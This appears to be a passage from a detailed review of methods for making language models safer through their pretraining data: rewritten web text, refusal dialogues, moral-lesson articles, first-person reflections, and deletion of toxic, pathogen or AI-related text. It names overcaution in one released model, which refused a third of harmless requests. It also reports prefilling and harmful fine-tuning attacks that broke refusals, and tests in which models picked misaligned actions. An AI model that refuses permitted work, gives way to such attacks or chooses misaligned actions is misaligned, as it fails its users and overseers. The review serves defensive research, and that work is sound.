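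They did not publish a count of how many facts survive in SafeWeb. The nearest evidence is TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. A model trained with the rewritten text scored 33.0 percent, compared with 34.6 for one trained only on pages that scored 0 and 35.2 for one trained on the raw web text. The differences are small enough to be noise, but they give no sign that the rewritten pages restored factual knowledge. (Adding the rewritten text did make models comply with fewer harmful requests, as the section on refusal dialogues describes.)

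### A postcard from Duluth

Maini and colleagues show one page next to its rewritten version. The original is an image-gallery caption surrounded by buttons and comment notices. The caption identifies a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, describes two Black victims still hanging and a third on the ground, and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States.

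In the rewritten version, a child tells a parent about an old postcard showing people hanging from trees. The parent explains that this was a lynching and a painful part of the country's history, and that it had to do with racism and a lack of respect for people who are different. The printed excerpt ends there, with a note that the conversation continues.

The excerpt keeps the postcard, the word "lynching" and the link to racism, and improves on the page by dropping the website clutter. It omits the city, the year, the number of victims and the fact that they were Black. It also omits the most disturbing fact on the page, that people bought these pictures as souvenirs. Some of these details may come up later in the conversation.

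The rewriter added a motive, a moral and trees. The caption doesn't mention trees, and the mob in Duluth hanged the three men from a light pole. The error is small, but models make this kind of error when they fill in a scene from the most common version of a story. A model pretrained on many such texts would learn the common version instead of what happened in each case.

The original page is a historical record of a crime and does not encourage violence, but under the rubric even a brief mention of a crime can earn a 3. Other pages about the Duluth lynchings would probably score about the same, so the rewriter would process most of them too. If one page loses a detail, a model can normally learn it from other pages, but not if the pipeline removes it from all of them.

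### The data safety report card

Maini and colleagues propose that anyone who releases a pretraining dataset should publish a data safety report card with it. The card shows how a sample of the dataset is distributed over the six safety scores, and how often harmful phrases occur per million tokens in each of 14 categories, such as violent crime, privacy, hate and elections. They listed about 50 phrases for each category and counted them with Infini-gram, a search tool for very large corpora.

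In their own data, the phrases were rarer in text with lower scores, and rarer in rewritten text than in the original. They note that the count should not reach zero, because explaining a harm requires naming it.

The phrase counts are hard to interpret for the same reason. The self-harm list includes "suicide hotline" and "do it yourself", so it counts help pages and home-improvement instructions. The hate list includes "hate speech", a phrase that opponents of hate speech often use. A rewriter can also lower the count by being vague, for example by replacing "mob lynching", which is on the violent-crimes list, with "very hurtful things", even if the reader no longer learns what happened.

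The score distribution is more useful, but it reflects the classifier's errors. A card would be much more informative if it included a small audit like the one above, showing how often a better judge confirms each score.

### Rewriting only the continuation

A model trained on fully rewritten pages gets little practice with hostile text, although users will type some. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) address this with a method they call self-improving pretraining. They split each document into a beginning and the next 128 tokens, and have a stronger model rewrite only those 128 tokens. The model in training reads any unsafe beginning unchanged and learns to continue it safely.

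If the car-repair post were split after its first sentence, "Only a moron opens the coolant cap on a hot engine," the rewritten continuation might be "The coolant is under pressure and can scald you, so wait until it cools." The model gets the insult as input and learns to write the useful advice.

Llama 3.1 8B would not rewrite unsafe text when Tan and colleagues asked it to, so they trained it to do so with reinforcement learning. Maini and colleagues used a model of the same size and family and do not mention this problem. For an unsafe continuation, the reward was the average of a safety score and a quality score. For a safe one, the rewriter earned a point only if it copied the text exactly. By the end of training, its output overlapped with safe originals by about 98 percent and with unsafe ones by about 63 percent. This training partly solves the problem of rewriters changing harmless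 text.

The stronger model also acts as a judge. It compares the original continuation, the rewritten one, and up to 16 that the model in training wrote. In the version that worked best, training made the highest-rated continuation more likely and the lowest-rated one less likely.

The main experiments continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on web text selected for unsafe content. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether each response was safe, and the safety score is the average across five sets of prompts. Quality is the percentage of comparisons that the further-trained model won against the original Llama 2 model, so 50 means no change.

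| Training method | Safety | Quality after ordinary beginnings | Quality after unsafe beginnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 75.5 | 54.5 | 52.6 |
| Rewritten continuations only | 86.5 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| One continuation by the model itself, no judge | 99.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Judge chooses among the original and 16 by the model | 91.1 | 73.6 | 77.7 |
| Same, with the rewritten continuation added | 88.9 | 72.5 | 75.4 |

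Rewriting alone improved safety by 11 points but did not improve quality. The best overall result used no rewritten text, and adding rewritten text to the candidates made the result slightly worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from the judge and the model's own attempts.

A high safety score can mean little, since the model in the third row got one after collapsing into strings of meaningless words and symbols, which the judge considered safe. The judge is asked only whether a text is safe, with no definition of "safe", and sees the continuation but not the beginning. When Tan and colleagues trained models from scratch, using rewritten text raised the safety score from 85.2 to 96.7, but both models wrote so poorly that they won less than 3 percent of the quality comparisons.

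The best model in the table responded safely to only 49 percent of the unsafe requests in one of the five sets, up from 35 percent for the model trained on raw text. The models were tested before post-training, so the results don't show whether the improvement lasts through it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower than ordinary pretraining, especially when the model writes its own candidates.

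### Keeping the text and adding a comment

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, by researchers at the Swiss university EPFL and elsewhere, leaves the original document intact and inserts a short comment called a reflection. It is written in the first person, in the voice of the assistant that the developers want the model to become. The reflection responds to the text before it in light of a constitution, a document with 35 articles on matters such as honesty, harm and privacy. It often cites an article by number.

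The researchers annotated every document that scored 3 or more and an equal amount of harmless text, so that the assistant's voice would not appear only next to harmful material. This came to 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus. The reflections average 53 tokens and total 2.7 billion, compared with 100 billion for SafeWeb. A special token marks the start of each one. The researchers blocked the model from using the reflection when predicting later words, so it learns the rest of the document as if the reflection were not there.

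Flagging harmless text by mistake does little damage under this design. An article on rainfall, for example, keeps its figures and gains a remark, which the prompt limits to one short sentence when the text is harmless.

The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion. They compared ordinary pretraining, pretraining that skipped the harmful documents, and versions with reflections throughout, only in the final stage, or both. All the models then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations whose answers used the same first-person voice.

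At the larger size, the model with reflections throughout chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, and scored about 18 points higher on the harder questions of a multiple-choice test about the constitution. At the smaller size, the gains were only 2 and 6 points. Reflections in the final stage alone did little for either measure, but they did make the model better at resisting attempts to talk it into harmful answers. General abilities and over-refusal stayed about the same.

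Voice mattered in tests at the smaller size, where third-person reflections and plain summaries did only about as well as ordinary pretraining on the constitution test. SafeWeb's teachers and podcast hosts also explain harm from an outsider's perspective, so they may not teach a model what values to hold, although the two designs differ in too many ways to be sure.

The gains depend heavily on post-training. Replacing the matching answers with ordinary ones raised the attack success rate from 12 to 39 percent for the model with reflections both throughout and at the end. Further training on chemistry lessons raised compliance with direct harmful requests from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent in all the models, and reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 5 percent safety data prevented the increase. The better choices in moral dilemmas were more durable.

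The evidence has other limits. The researchers measured choices by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, because models this small often hedged or refused when they answered freely. They found that only 42.8 percent of the risk labels in the dilemma benchmark were correct, and kept only those. The ordinary model did best in one category, resistance to being corrected by humans. The researchers trained each setup with one random seed. Writing the reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice the 6,300 needed to pretrain a 3-billion-parameter model, although the same reflections can be used to train many models.

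They also tested the downloadable model of Maini and colleagues, which was trained on ten times as many tokens as their own small models. It had a lower attack success rate but refused 33.2 percent of harmless requests, compared with 13.6 to 17.2 percent for their models. When they applied their own post-training to its base model, over-refusal fell to 17.3 percent and the attack success rate rose. Much of the over-refusal therefore came from the original instruction tuning rather than the rewritten corpus.

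### Hard cases for a rewriter

A propaganda speech, a threatening letter in a court record and a memoir that quotes the slurs its author heard all lose their value as evidence when paraphrased. Requiring every sentence to be safe by itself practically forbids quotation. Exact wording also matters for moderation, because a model that has read only descriptions of insults may miss real ones. Reflections and control tokens both keep the wording, so they suit such texts better than rewriting does. A developer could also exempt historical archives and literature from rewriting.

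Other texts contain facts that are dangerous in any framing. If a page gives working steps for making a nerve agent, a teacher's script that keeps the steps and adds warnings still teaches them. A script that omits the steps in effect deletes the content and adds warnings. The prompts tell an 8-billion-parameter model to retain all ideas and to remove harmful content, and leave it to decide which instruction to follow. Rewriting may even make the facts easier to learn, since Tan and colleagues cite research in which varied rewrites of a document improved what models learned from it. Private details raise the same problem. A page that publishes someone's address scores 5 and becomes a refusal dialogue, but the address stays in the corpus if the invented user repeats it in the request.

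A rewriter can also moralize or invent details. The prompts practically require moralizing, which can replace an account of who did what to whom, as when the parent explains lynching as a lack of respect. Invented details are harder to spot because the dialogue can still read fluently. Software could compare the names, dates and numbers in each rewritten text with those in the original and send poor matches back for rewriting. This check would have caught the missing city and year in the postcard excerpt, but not the error about the trees.

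## Refusal dialogues and moral lessons in the pretraining corpus

The rewriter in the previous section handles pages that score 1 to 3. Maini and colleagues considered rewriting unsuitable for pages that score 4 or 5, and instead turned those pages into two other datasets. RefuseWeb consists of dialogues in which someone declines a harmful request, and Moral Education consists of short articles based on those dialogues.

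### From a harmful page to a moral lesson

A language model writes each RefuseWeb dialogue between a user and an assistant from a harmful page. The user asks for something based on the page, in a category such as harassment, hacking, fraud or disinformation. The assistant acknowledges the request without judging the user, declines it, briefly explains what is wrong with it and, where it makes sense, suggests an alternative. The tone has to stay respectful throughout.

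Suppose a forum page explains how to break into a former partner's email account. In a refusal dialogue based on it, a man might ask a friend to help him read his ex-wife's messages. The friend says she can see he is worried about the custody hearing, but she won't help, because reading someone's mail without permission violates their privacy and is usually a crime. She suggests asking a lawyer which messages a court could request.

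The speakers in this example are friends because the software replaces "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles, such as student and teacher, when it prepares the text for training. The varied labels should keep refusals from depending on one pair, and they also teach the model that people in general decline such requests. The reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, by contrast, always use the voice of one particular assistant.

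Llama 3.1 8B rewrites each dialogue as a Moral Education article, in the third person and in a style suited to an ethics blog or a school website. The prompt includes instructions to use headings and to focus on the principle rather than the conversation. For example, the email dialogue might become an article on respecting digital privacy after a breakup.

The refusal dialogue and the article keep little of the original page. The dialogue contains one request based on the page, and the article contains its subject and a reason not to do something. That is probably what a developer wants done with a hacking guide, but a history page that quotes racist propaganda could also score 4, and its historical content would be lost.

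Scoring errors cause a different problem. In the audit described in the previous section, nearly all the sampled documents marked 4 deserved a lower score. That audit used a different corpus and only one of the two scorers, but if RefuseWeb's sources are at all similar, many of its dialogues are based on pages that were harmless or only mildly offensive. The model writing such a dialogue has to either invent a harmful request or show someone declining a harmless one, and the second option would teach over-refusal.

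### Why early refusals might last longer

Developers can easily teach refusals in post-training. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), if about 5 percent of the instruction-tuning examples are refusals, the model often responds safely to about 95 percent of toxic prompts. For each example, a prompt $x$ with a reply $y$, this training raises only $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the log-probability of the reply given the prompt. The model learns what to say after a harmful request but not to predict the request itself. In pretraining, the dialogue is ordinary text and the model learns to predict all of it:

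$$\log \pi_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The extra term, $\log \pi_\theta(x)$, trains the model on the wording of harmful requests, which may help it recognize them but also teaches it to write them.

The refusals a model learns in post-training seem to have little to do with what it knows about right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examines the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity that largely determines whether it refuses. In the open model OLMo 3, only about a tenth of this pattern overlapped with the activity that represents moral content. Removing the pattern lowered the refusal rate from 25 percent to zero but barely changed the model's score on moral judgments (0.73 and 0.75).

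Every refusal in RefuseWeb includes a reason, and Moral Education repeats the reasons in a different format. A model that sees these reasons throughout pretraining might connect refusing with its understanding of harm, which would make refusals harder to remove. This is a guess, since nobody appears to have measured the refusal direction in a model pretrained this way.

Another argument for including refusals in pretraining is that they may survive later training. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that fine-tuned models tend to revert toward their pretraining data. If that data contains refusals, a model that reverts would still refuse some requests.

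Maini and colleagues make a similar argument, which they call the Outer Onion Hypothesis. They propose that post-training can remove risks near the surface of a model, but that risks absorbed early in pretraining are much harder to remove. If the same is true of good behavior, refusals should be most durable when they are in the corpus from the start.

Sam and colleagues tested this with the same datasets by training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They added the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons from the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or never. Until the additions began, the models trained only on safe text. With ordinary sampling, the base models that got the additions after 20 or 60 percent of training were the safest. After benign fine-tuning, the models that got them after 20 percent did best.

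Sam and colleagues suggest that introducing safety data very early in pretraining may interfere with learning basic language and leave the model with shallow rules. Models that received safety data later were also trained on less synthetic text, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, although more synthetic text did not consistently make models safer.

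### The step-by-step test

Maini and colleagues measured the effect of each dataset by adding them to the corpus one at a time. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for each mixture, following the recipe of SmolLM2, an open family of small models. They gave all the models the same instruction tuning, which included safety data with refusals, and then benign fine-tuning on GSM8K. The table shows the attack success rate after that last step:

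| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages that scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

The safe-only model did worse than the one trained on raw text (see the section on deletion). Each of the three later additions lowered the rate, the refusal dialogues by 8.5 points and the moral lessons by 5.1. Maini and colleagues write that moral education "brings the largest gain", but in their figures its gain was the smallest of the three, both in points and as a share of the remaining rate.

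Even that gain is uncertain, because the section on harmfulness tags gives a rate of 23.0 percent for what appears to be the same mixture. If that figure is correct, the moral lessons lowered the rate by only 2.1 points, which could easily be due to variation between training runs.

All these rates were measured after the mathematics fine-tuning, which served as a stress test. Before it, the models seldom complied with harmful requests, whatever their pretraining data. Maini and colleagues describe these earlier rates as near zero, but they also say that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled after fine-tuning, which would mean it started at roughly 10 percent. The later rates therefore show how well refusals survive further training, but they are weak evidence of how the models behave without fine-tuning.

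### The headline figure

In the abstract of the conference paper, Maini and colleagues claim that their method lowers attack success rates from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. They do not mention there that 38.8 is the rate after benign fine-tuning. (In the introduction to the preprint, they give the lower figure as 8.3.)

The rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons account for the drop from 38.8 to 20.0, which is 18.8 of the 30.4 points. Harmfulness tags and the SafeBeam decoder account for the other 11.6 points, or 38 percent of the total. If 23.0 is used instead of 20.0, the tags and decoder account for 48 percent. The data roughly halved the rate, and the tags and decoder then reduced the remaining rate by more than half.

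A company that serves the model with SafeBeam might therefore see something like the headline rate after such fine-tuning. With ordinary sampling, the model would more likely comply with 20 to 23 percent of harmful requests, which is still a large improvement over training on raw web text.

### General ability

The next table shows the averages over nine standard benchmarks, with four of the individual scores. Maini and colleagues did not report a score for refusals without moral lessons:

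| Pretraining data | Average | GSM8K | Winogrande | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 42.8% | 7.0% | 57.5% | 35.2% | 27.4% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 42.7% | 5.7% | 58.6% | 34.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 43.5% | 7.7% | 61.2% | 33.0% | 28.7% |
| Plus refusals and moral lessons | 42.9% | 4.7% | 60.6% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

The averages differ by less than a point, which supports the claim that the additions do little harm overall. The largest relative loss is on GSM8K, where the refusals and moral lessons lowered the score from 7.7 to 4.7 percent, or about 40 fewer correct answers out of 1,319. The score on Winogrande, which tests common sense in working out what a pronoun refers to, was about three points higher than with raw text.

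I would not draw strong conclusions from either change. Sam and colleagues found the opposite pattern on GSM8K, where a model with all the additions from the start scored 7.4 percent and a safe-only model scored 4.9 percent.

The benchmarks are also too hard for models of this size to show much about lost ability. MMLU has four answer options, so guessing gives 25 percent, and no model scored above 29 percent. CommonsenseQA has five options, and the models scored between 18.8 and 20.9 percent, which is no better than guessing. These results therefore don't rule out a loss of ability in a larger model that can do the tasks.

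### Harmless requests that sound alarming

Maini and colleagues tested over-refusal on 300 harmless requests from PHTest that resemble harmful ones. In the results section, they write that safety pretraining does not seem to reduce helpfulness or increase over-refusal, and their chart caption says it maintains or improves helpfulness. But in the introduction they concede "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" and refer the reader to the results section.

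The text doesn't resolve the contradiction or give percentages for the test. With only 300 requests, small differences would be hard to detect. If a model refuses 15 percent of them, its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 19 percent.

The later evidence is also mixed. Sam and colleagues found that adding the safety data in the first fifth of pretraining made models slightly more willing to answer everyday requests under ordinary sampling. The released model's high over-refusal rate (see the previous section) seems to come mostly from its instruction tuning.

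Refusals and moral lessons may also differ in how much over-refusal they cause. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety fine-tuning on refusal statements alone, on the reasons alone, and on both together. Models trained only on reasons refused fewer harmless requests than the other two groups, with safety sets from 256 to 2,048 examples. Moral Education resembles the reasons-only data, since it explains the harm without including a refusal. A developer worried about over-refusal might therefore add the articles without the dialogues, but nobody seems to have tried this in pretraining.

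### What the design leaves open

The order in which Maini and colleagues added the datasets affects how much each one seems to contribute. They tested refusals only on top of rewritten text, and moral lessons only on top of both. If the three partly teach the same thing, whichever comes last will look least useful. A model trained on safe pages and refusals alone would show whether the 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, which are expensive to produce, are necessary. Testing every combination of the three would take eight models. They trained four of these, plus one on raw text.

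The amount of safety text also grew with each step, and the moral lessons are rewritten refusals, so their effect may come from repetition rather than from moral reasoning. Maini and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the model "begins to internalize principles". A control that replaced the moral lessons with the same number of extra refusal dialogues would test their interpretation.

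The training data also partly overlaps with the tests. The eight categories of harm in the RefuseWeb prompt are among the ten in JailbreakBench, one of the four collections of harmful requests used in the test. Both the dialogues and the test prompts mostly consist of a direct request that calls for an immediate refusal. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with this format, so it might not carry over to requests hidden in a story or spread over a long conversation.

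Finally, the attack success rate counts only replies that an automated judge considers compliant. Li and colleagues point out that small models sometimes neither refuse nor comply, but write something irrelevant or incoherent. A model fresh from mathematics training might answer a harmful request with confused arithmetic, which would count as safe. Li and colleagues therefore also report how often a model gives no recognizable refusal. Having people grade a few hundred replies would show how much this affects the results here.

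### Outside tests

In June 2026, Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested the released SafeLM model against their own models of the same size. Both SafeLM and an ordinary model with standard safety post-training almost never complied with direct harmful requests.

They then used a prefilling attack, which puts the first 20 characters of a harmful answer into the model's reply and lets the model continue. Both SafeLM and the ordinary model were easy to break this way. A plausible explanation is that the RefuseWeb prompt specifies dialogues in which the assistant refuses at once, so a model trained on them gets no practice at stopping after it has begun to comply.

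Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on harmful requests with harmful answers, mixed with a few of each model's original training examples. Afterwards, both SafeLM and the ordinary model complied with more than 75 percent of harmful requests. SafeLM with the SafeBeam decoder still complied with more than 60 percent. (If the released model never saw harmfulness tags, as its file names suggest, SafeBeam had little to work with.)

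The paper's own method did much better. It inserts a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after every passage of up to about 100 words, in both pretraining and post-training. After the harmful fine-tuning, that model complied with 7 percent of requests. This protection depended on the provider controlling the fine-tuning data and the prompt format. Without that control, the rate rose to 79.5 percent.

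The step-by-step test used harmless fine-tuning data, so these results do not contradict it. Together, they suggest that refusals in the corpus help against accidental damage but do much less against someone who deliberately trains the model to comply. However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the refusal data, because SafeLM and the Tsinghua models also differ in the rest of their pretraining data and in their post-training.

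Independent groups have tested the finished model, but none appears to have published a pretraining run on RefuseWeb or Moral Education. Sam and colleagues used both datasets, but they are largely the same team as Maini and colleagues. Anyone can download the data, but in October 2025 Maini and colleagues' project page still listed the training code as "Stay Tuned!", so another group would have had to rebuild the training setup from the paper.

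## Comparison with deleting harmful text

Developers already delete harmful text from their corpora, so marking or rewriting it is worth the trouble only where deletion does worse. Critics of deletion argue that it removes useful text along with the harmful text, and that a model that has never seen harmful text may not recognize it, which makes the model harder to correct later. Most defenders of deletion are concerned with dangerous knowledge, which a model can't reveal if it never learned it.

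### What toxicity filters cost in 2021

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured the first cost at DeepMind. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a public web corpus, after deleting every document that Perspective API scored above a threshold. They then drew 25 continuations of each test prompt. The table shows the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic:

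| Highest score allowed in the training data | Documents kept | After harmless prompts | After toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Deletion reduced toxic output but removed a lot of text. Only 0.6 percent of C4 documents score 0.5 or more, the point at which the classifier rates a document more likely toxic than not, and even the loosest filter deleted about 25 documents for each of these. Filtering the output worked better and required no deletion of training text. When the researchers let the model trained on all of C4 write up to four continuations and stopped at the first that a separate classifier rated clean, the chances of toxic output fell to 5 and 31 percent.

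The filtered models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, especially text about marginalized groups or in their dialects. Welbl and colleagues attribute this to filters that delete too much of this text, which leaves a model less able to write about these groups, even positively. Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But they often disagreed with the classifier about the few outputs it still scored as highly toxic, so further reductions in the score meant little.

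C4's creators had already removed pages that contained words from a blocklist, so the experiment measured the drawbacks of a second round of deletion.

### Adding 4chan on purpose

The second argument against deletion, about recognition, has some support from the tests described earlier, in which Maini and colleagues' model trained only on safe pages complied with more harmful requests than their model trained on raw text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a Harvard team separate from the Tsinghua researchers in the previous section, tested the argument directly by adding toxic text. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from the message board 4chan, which made up 0 to 25 percent of the mixture in steps of 5 points. They trained two models on each mixture.

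They then tried two ways to make the finished models less toxic without changing the weights: a prompt asking for respectful output, and steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes. For steering, they trained simple classifiers to find a direction in that activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushed the activity away from the toxic side in 30 of the model's attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens).

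The table compares clean data with the 10 percent mixture. The first two pairs of columns give Perspective API toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts. The last pair gives prediction error on ordinary web text, where a rise means the model has lost general ability.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Error, clean | Error, 10% 4chan |
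|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering lowered its ToxiGen score by 33 points, compared with 5 for the clean model, with almost no loss of general ability. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10 percent of the training data and rose again at higher shares.

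The 4chan model's advantage is smaller than it first appears in the table, because steering of the same strength damaged that model more than the clean one. Comparing the two at similar levels of error is fairer. On RealToxicityPrompts, they were then practically tied. The 4chan model with medium steering scored 14.28 at an error of 2.85, and the clean model with strong steering scored 13.33 at an error of 2.88. The 4chan model keeps a clear lead on ToxiGen, whose prompts concern 13 demographic groups.

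The proposed explanation starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so that the directions for different concepts have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

If the direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for, say, informal speech, pushing the model's activity 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from informal speech, which makes the text worse. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only 2 units. In a toy network with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped more with other patterns, and the overlap shrank as researchers added examples. By analogy, a model trained on little toxic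 text should have a toxicity direction that overlaps more with other concepts, making toxicity hard to suppress without side effects.

The evidence from the 1-billion-parameter models is indirect because the researchers did not measure entanglement in them. Simple classifiers read toxicity from the internal activity of the 25 percent 4chan model about one percentage point more accurately on average, and more of its attention heads gave very accurate readings. Steering relies on the best heads, so this gain could matter more than the average suggests.

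The pattern also appeared with methods other than steering. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model scored 38.86 on ToxiGen and the model trained on the 10 percent 4chan mixture scored 27.45. Fine-tuning on example answers brought the two models almost level, at 39.27 and 37.62, although the 4chan model had started out 8 points more toxic. In an attack that searches for prompts that elicit harmful answers, strong steering cut the success rate to 46 percent for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the 4chan model, but with 200 prompts that difference could be chance.

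Li and colleagues also compared their method with marking. They reproduced the labels of Prabhumoye and colleagues, which are written as ordinary text next to each sentence, and asked the model for non-toxic output. The better version scored 18.99 on ToxiGen, close to the score of the clean model with strong steering, but 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts, hardly better than no treatment. Li and colleagues do not state which mixture they labeled. If it was C4 alone, there was little toxic text to label, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well marking works on a raw corpus.

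### Deleting a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute instead wanted a model that would lack certain knowledge even after someone downloaded it and tried to train that knowledge back in. They chose harmless facts about viruses and other pathogens as a stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons.

They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The strong filter deleted any document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. A weaker filter sent the flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier, which approved nearly half of them for training. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as pretraining.

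Testing for missing knowledge was difficult because always choosing the longest of the four answers on the public test gives 46 percent correct. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no loss of general ability.

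They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, in 10,000 steps. Earlier defenses, all applied to finished models, had failed within a few hundred steps. The best of these was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models, because they had no hidden knowledge for the training to restore.

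The protection has limits:

- **Information in the prompt.** When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in front of the model, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking did stop this, so the two methods complement each other, but fine-tuning combined with supplied passages defeated every defense they tried.
- **A determined attacker.** The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so an attacker could easily run it for longer. The researchers think good training material is the harder thing to get, since the public dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.
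- **Weak models.** The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the public test, and none of the models learned to hold a conversation. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts.

In one failed experiment, the researchers had a language model write false versions of the documents used in the fine-tuning attack and added them to the final training stage, hoping that false beliefs would protect the models better than ignorance. The false documents gave no clear improvement and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that text full of biological vocabulary helped the models guess. Rewriting that keeps a dangerous subject's vocabulary but removes the steps might have a similar effect.

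### Deleting single words

Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a page about farming may contain one paragraph about disease. Rathi and Radford compared document filters with their token filters for medical text, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect as a slowdown, which is how many times less computation a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict medical articles as badly as the filtered model. For their largest model, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold when they replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder and about 30-fold when they deleted whole documents. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

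Token filtering also left the model able to learn to refuse medical questions. The researchers trained each model to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

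The token-filtered model recognizes medicine only by its unfamiliar words, so its refusals are crude. In tests, the filtered models were much worse than the ordinary model at distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about infectious disease while answering those about headaches.

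The 7,000-fold figure measures how well a model predicts text, which the filter directly impairs. Fine-tuning restored the knowledge with far less effort than the figure suggests, though the model trained with tokens removed still needed about 13 times as much training material as one that underwent standard unlearning after pretraining. The researchers also warn that larger models might learn a subject from the few passages that get past the filter.

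### Deleting stories about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting text about AI systems with adding such text. Web text contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model trained on them might behave similarly when asked to act as an AI assistant.

The researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The first was trained on ordinary text, and the second on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents (news reports, science fiction, research papers and so on) about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems choose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The test gives the model scenarios with two possible actions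 and counts how often it picks the misaligned one. The researchers based the synthetic documents on the scenarios in the first column below and wrote none for those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI deleted | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

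Deletion helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Many of the examples are stories in which an AI system considers the bad option and rejects it, a choice that is absent from the filtered text. Refusal dialogues similarly show a harmful request and someone declining it.

The test has only two options, so guessing would select the misaligned action 50 percent of the time. The base model, trained on ordinary text, selected it 45 percent of the time, which suggests little preference either way. Adding stories of aligned AI gave the model a strong preference for the aligned action. Adding stories of misaligned AI changed the rate only slightly, and only on scenarios that matched the stories.

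After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good stories chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. It also did better than the model trained on filtered text. The model trained with bad stories was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be the effect Li and colleagues found with 4chan data, in which early exposure makes unwanted behavior easier to train away.

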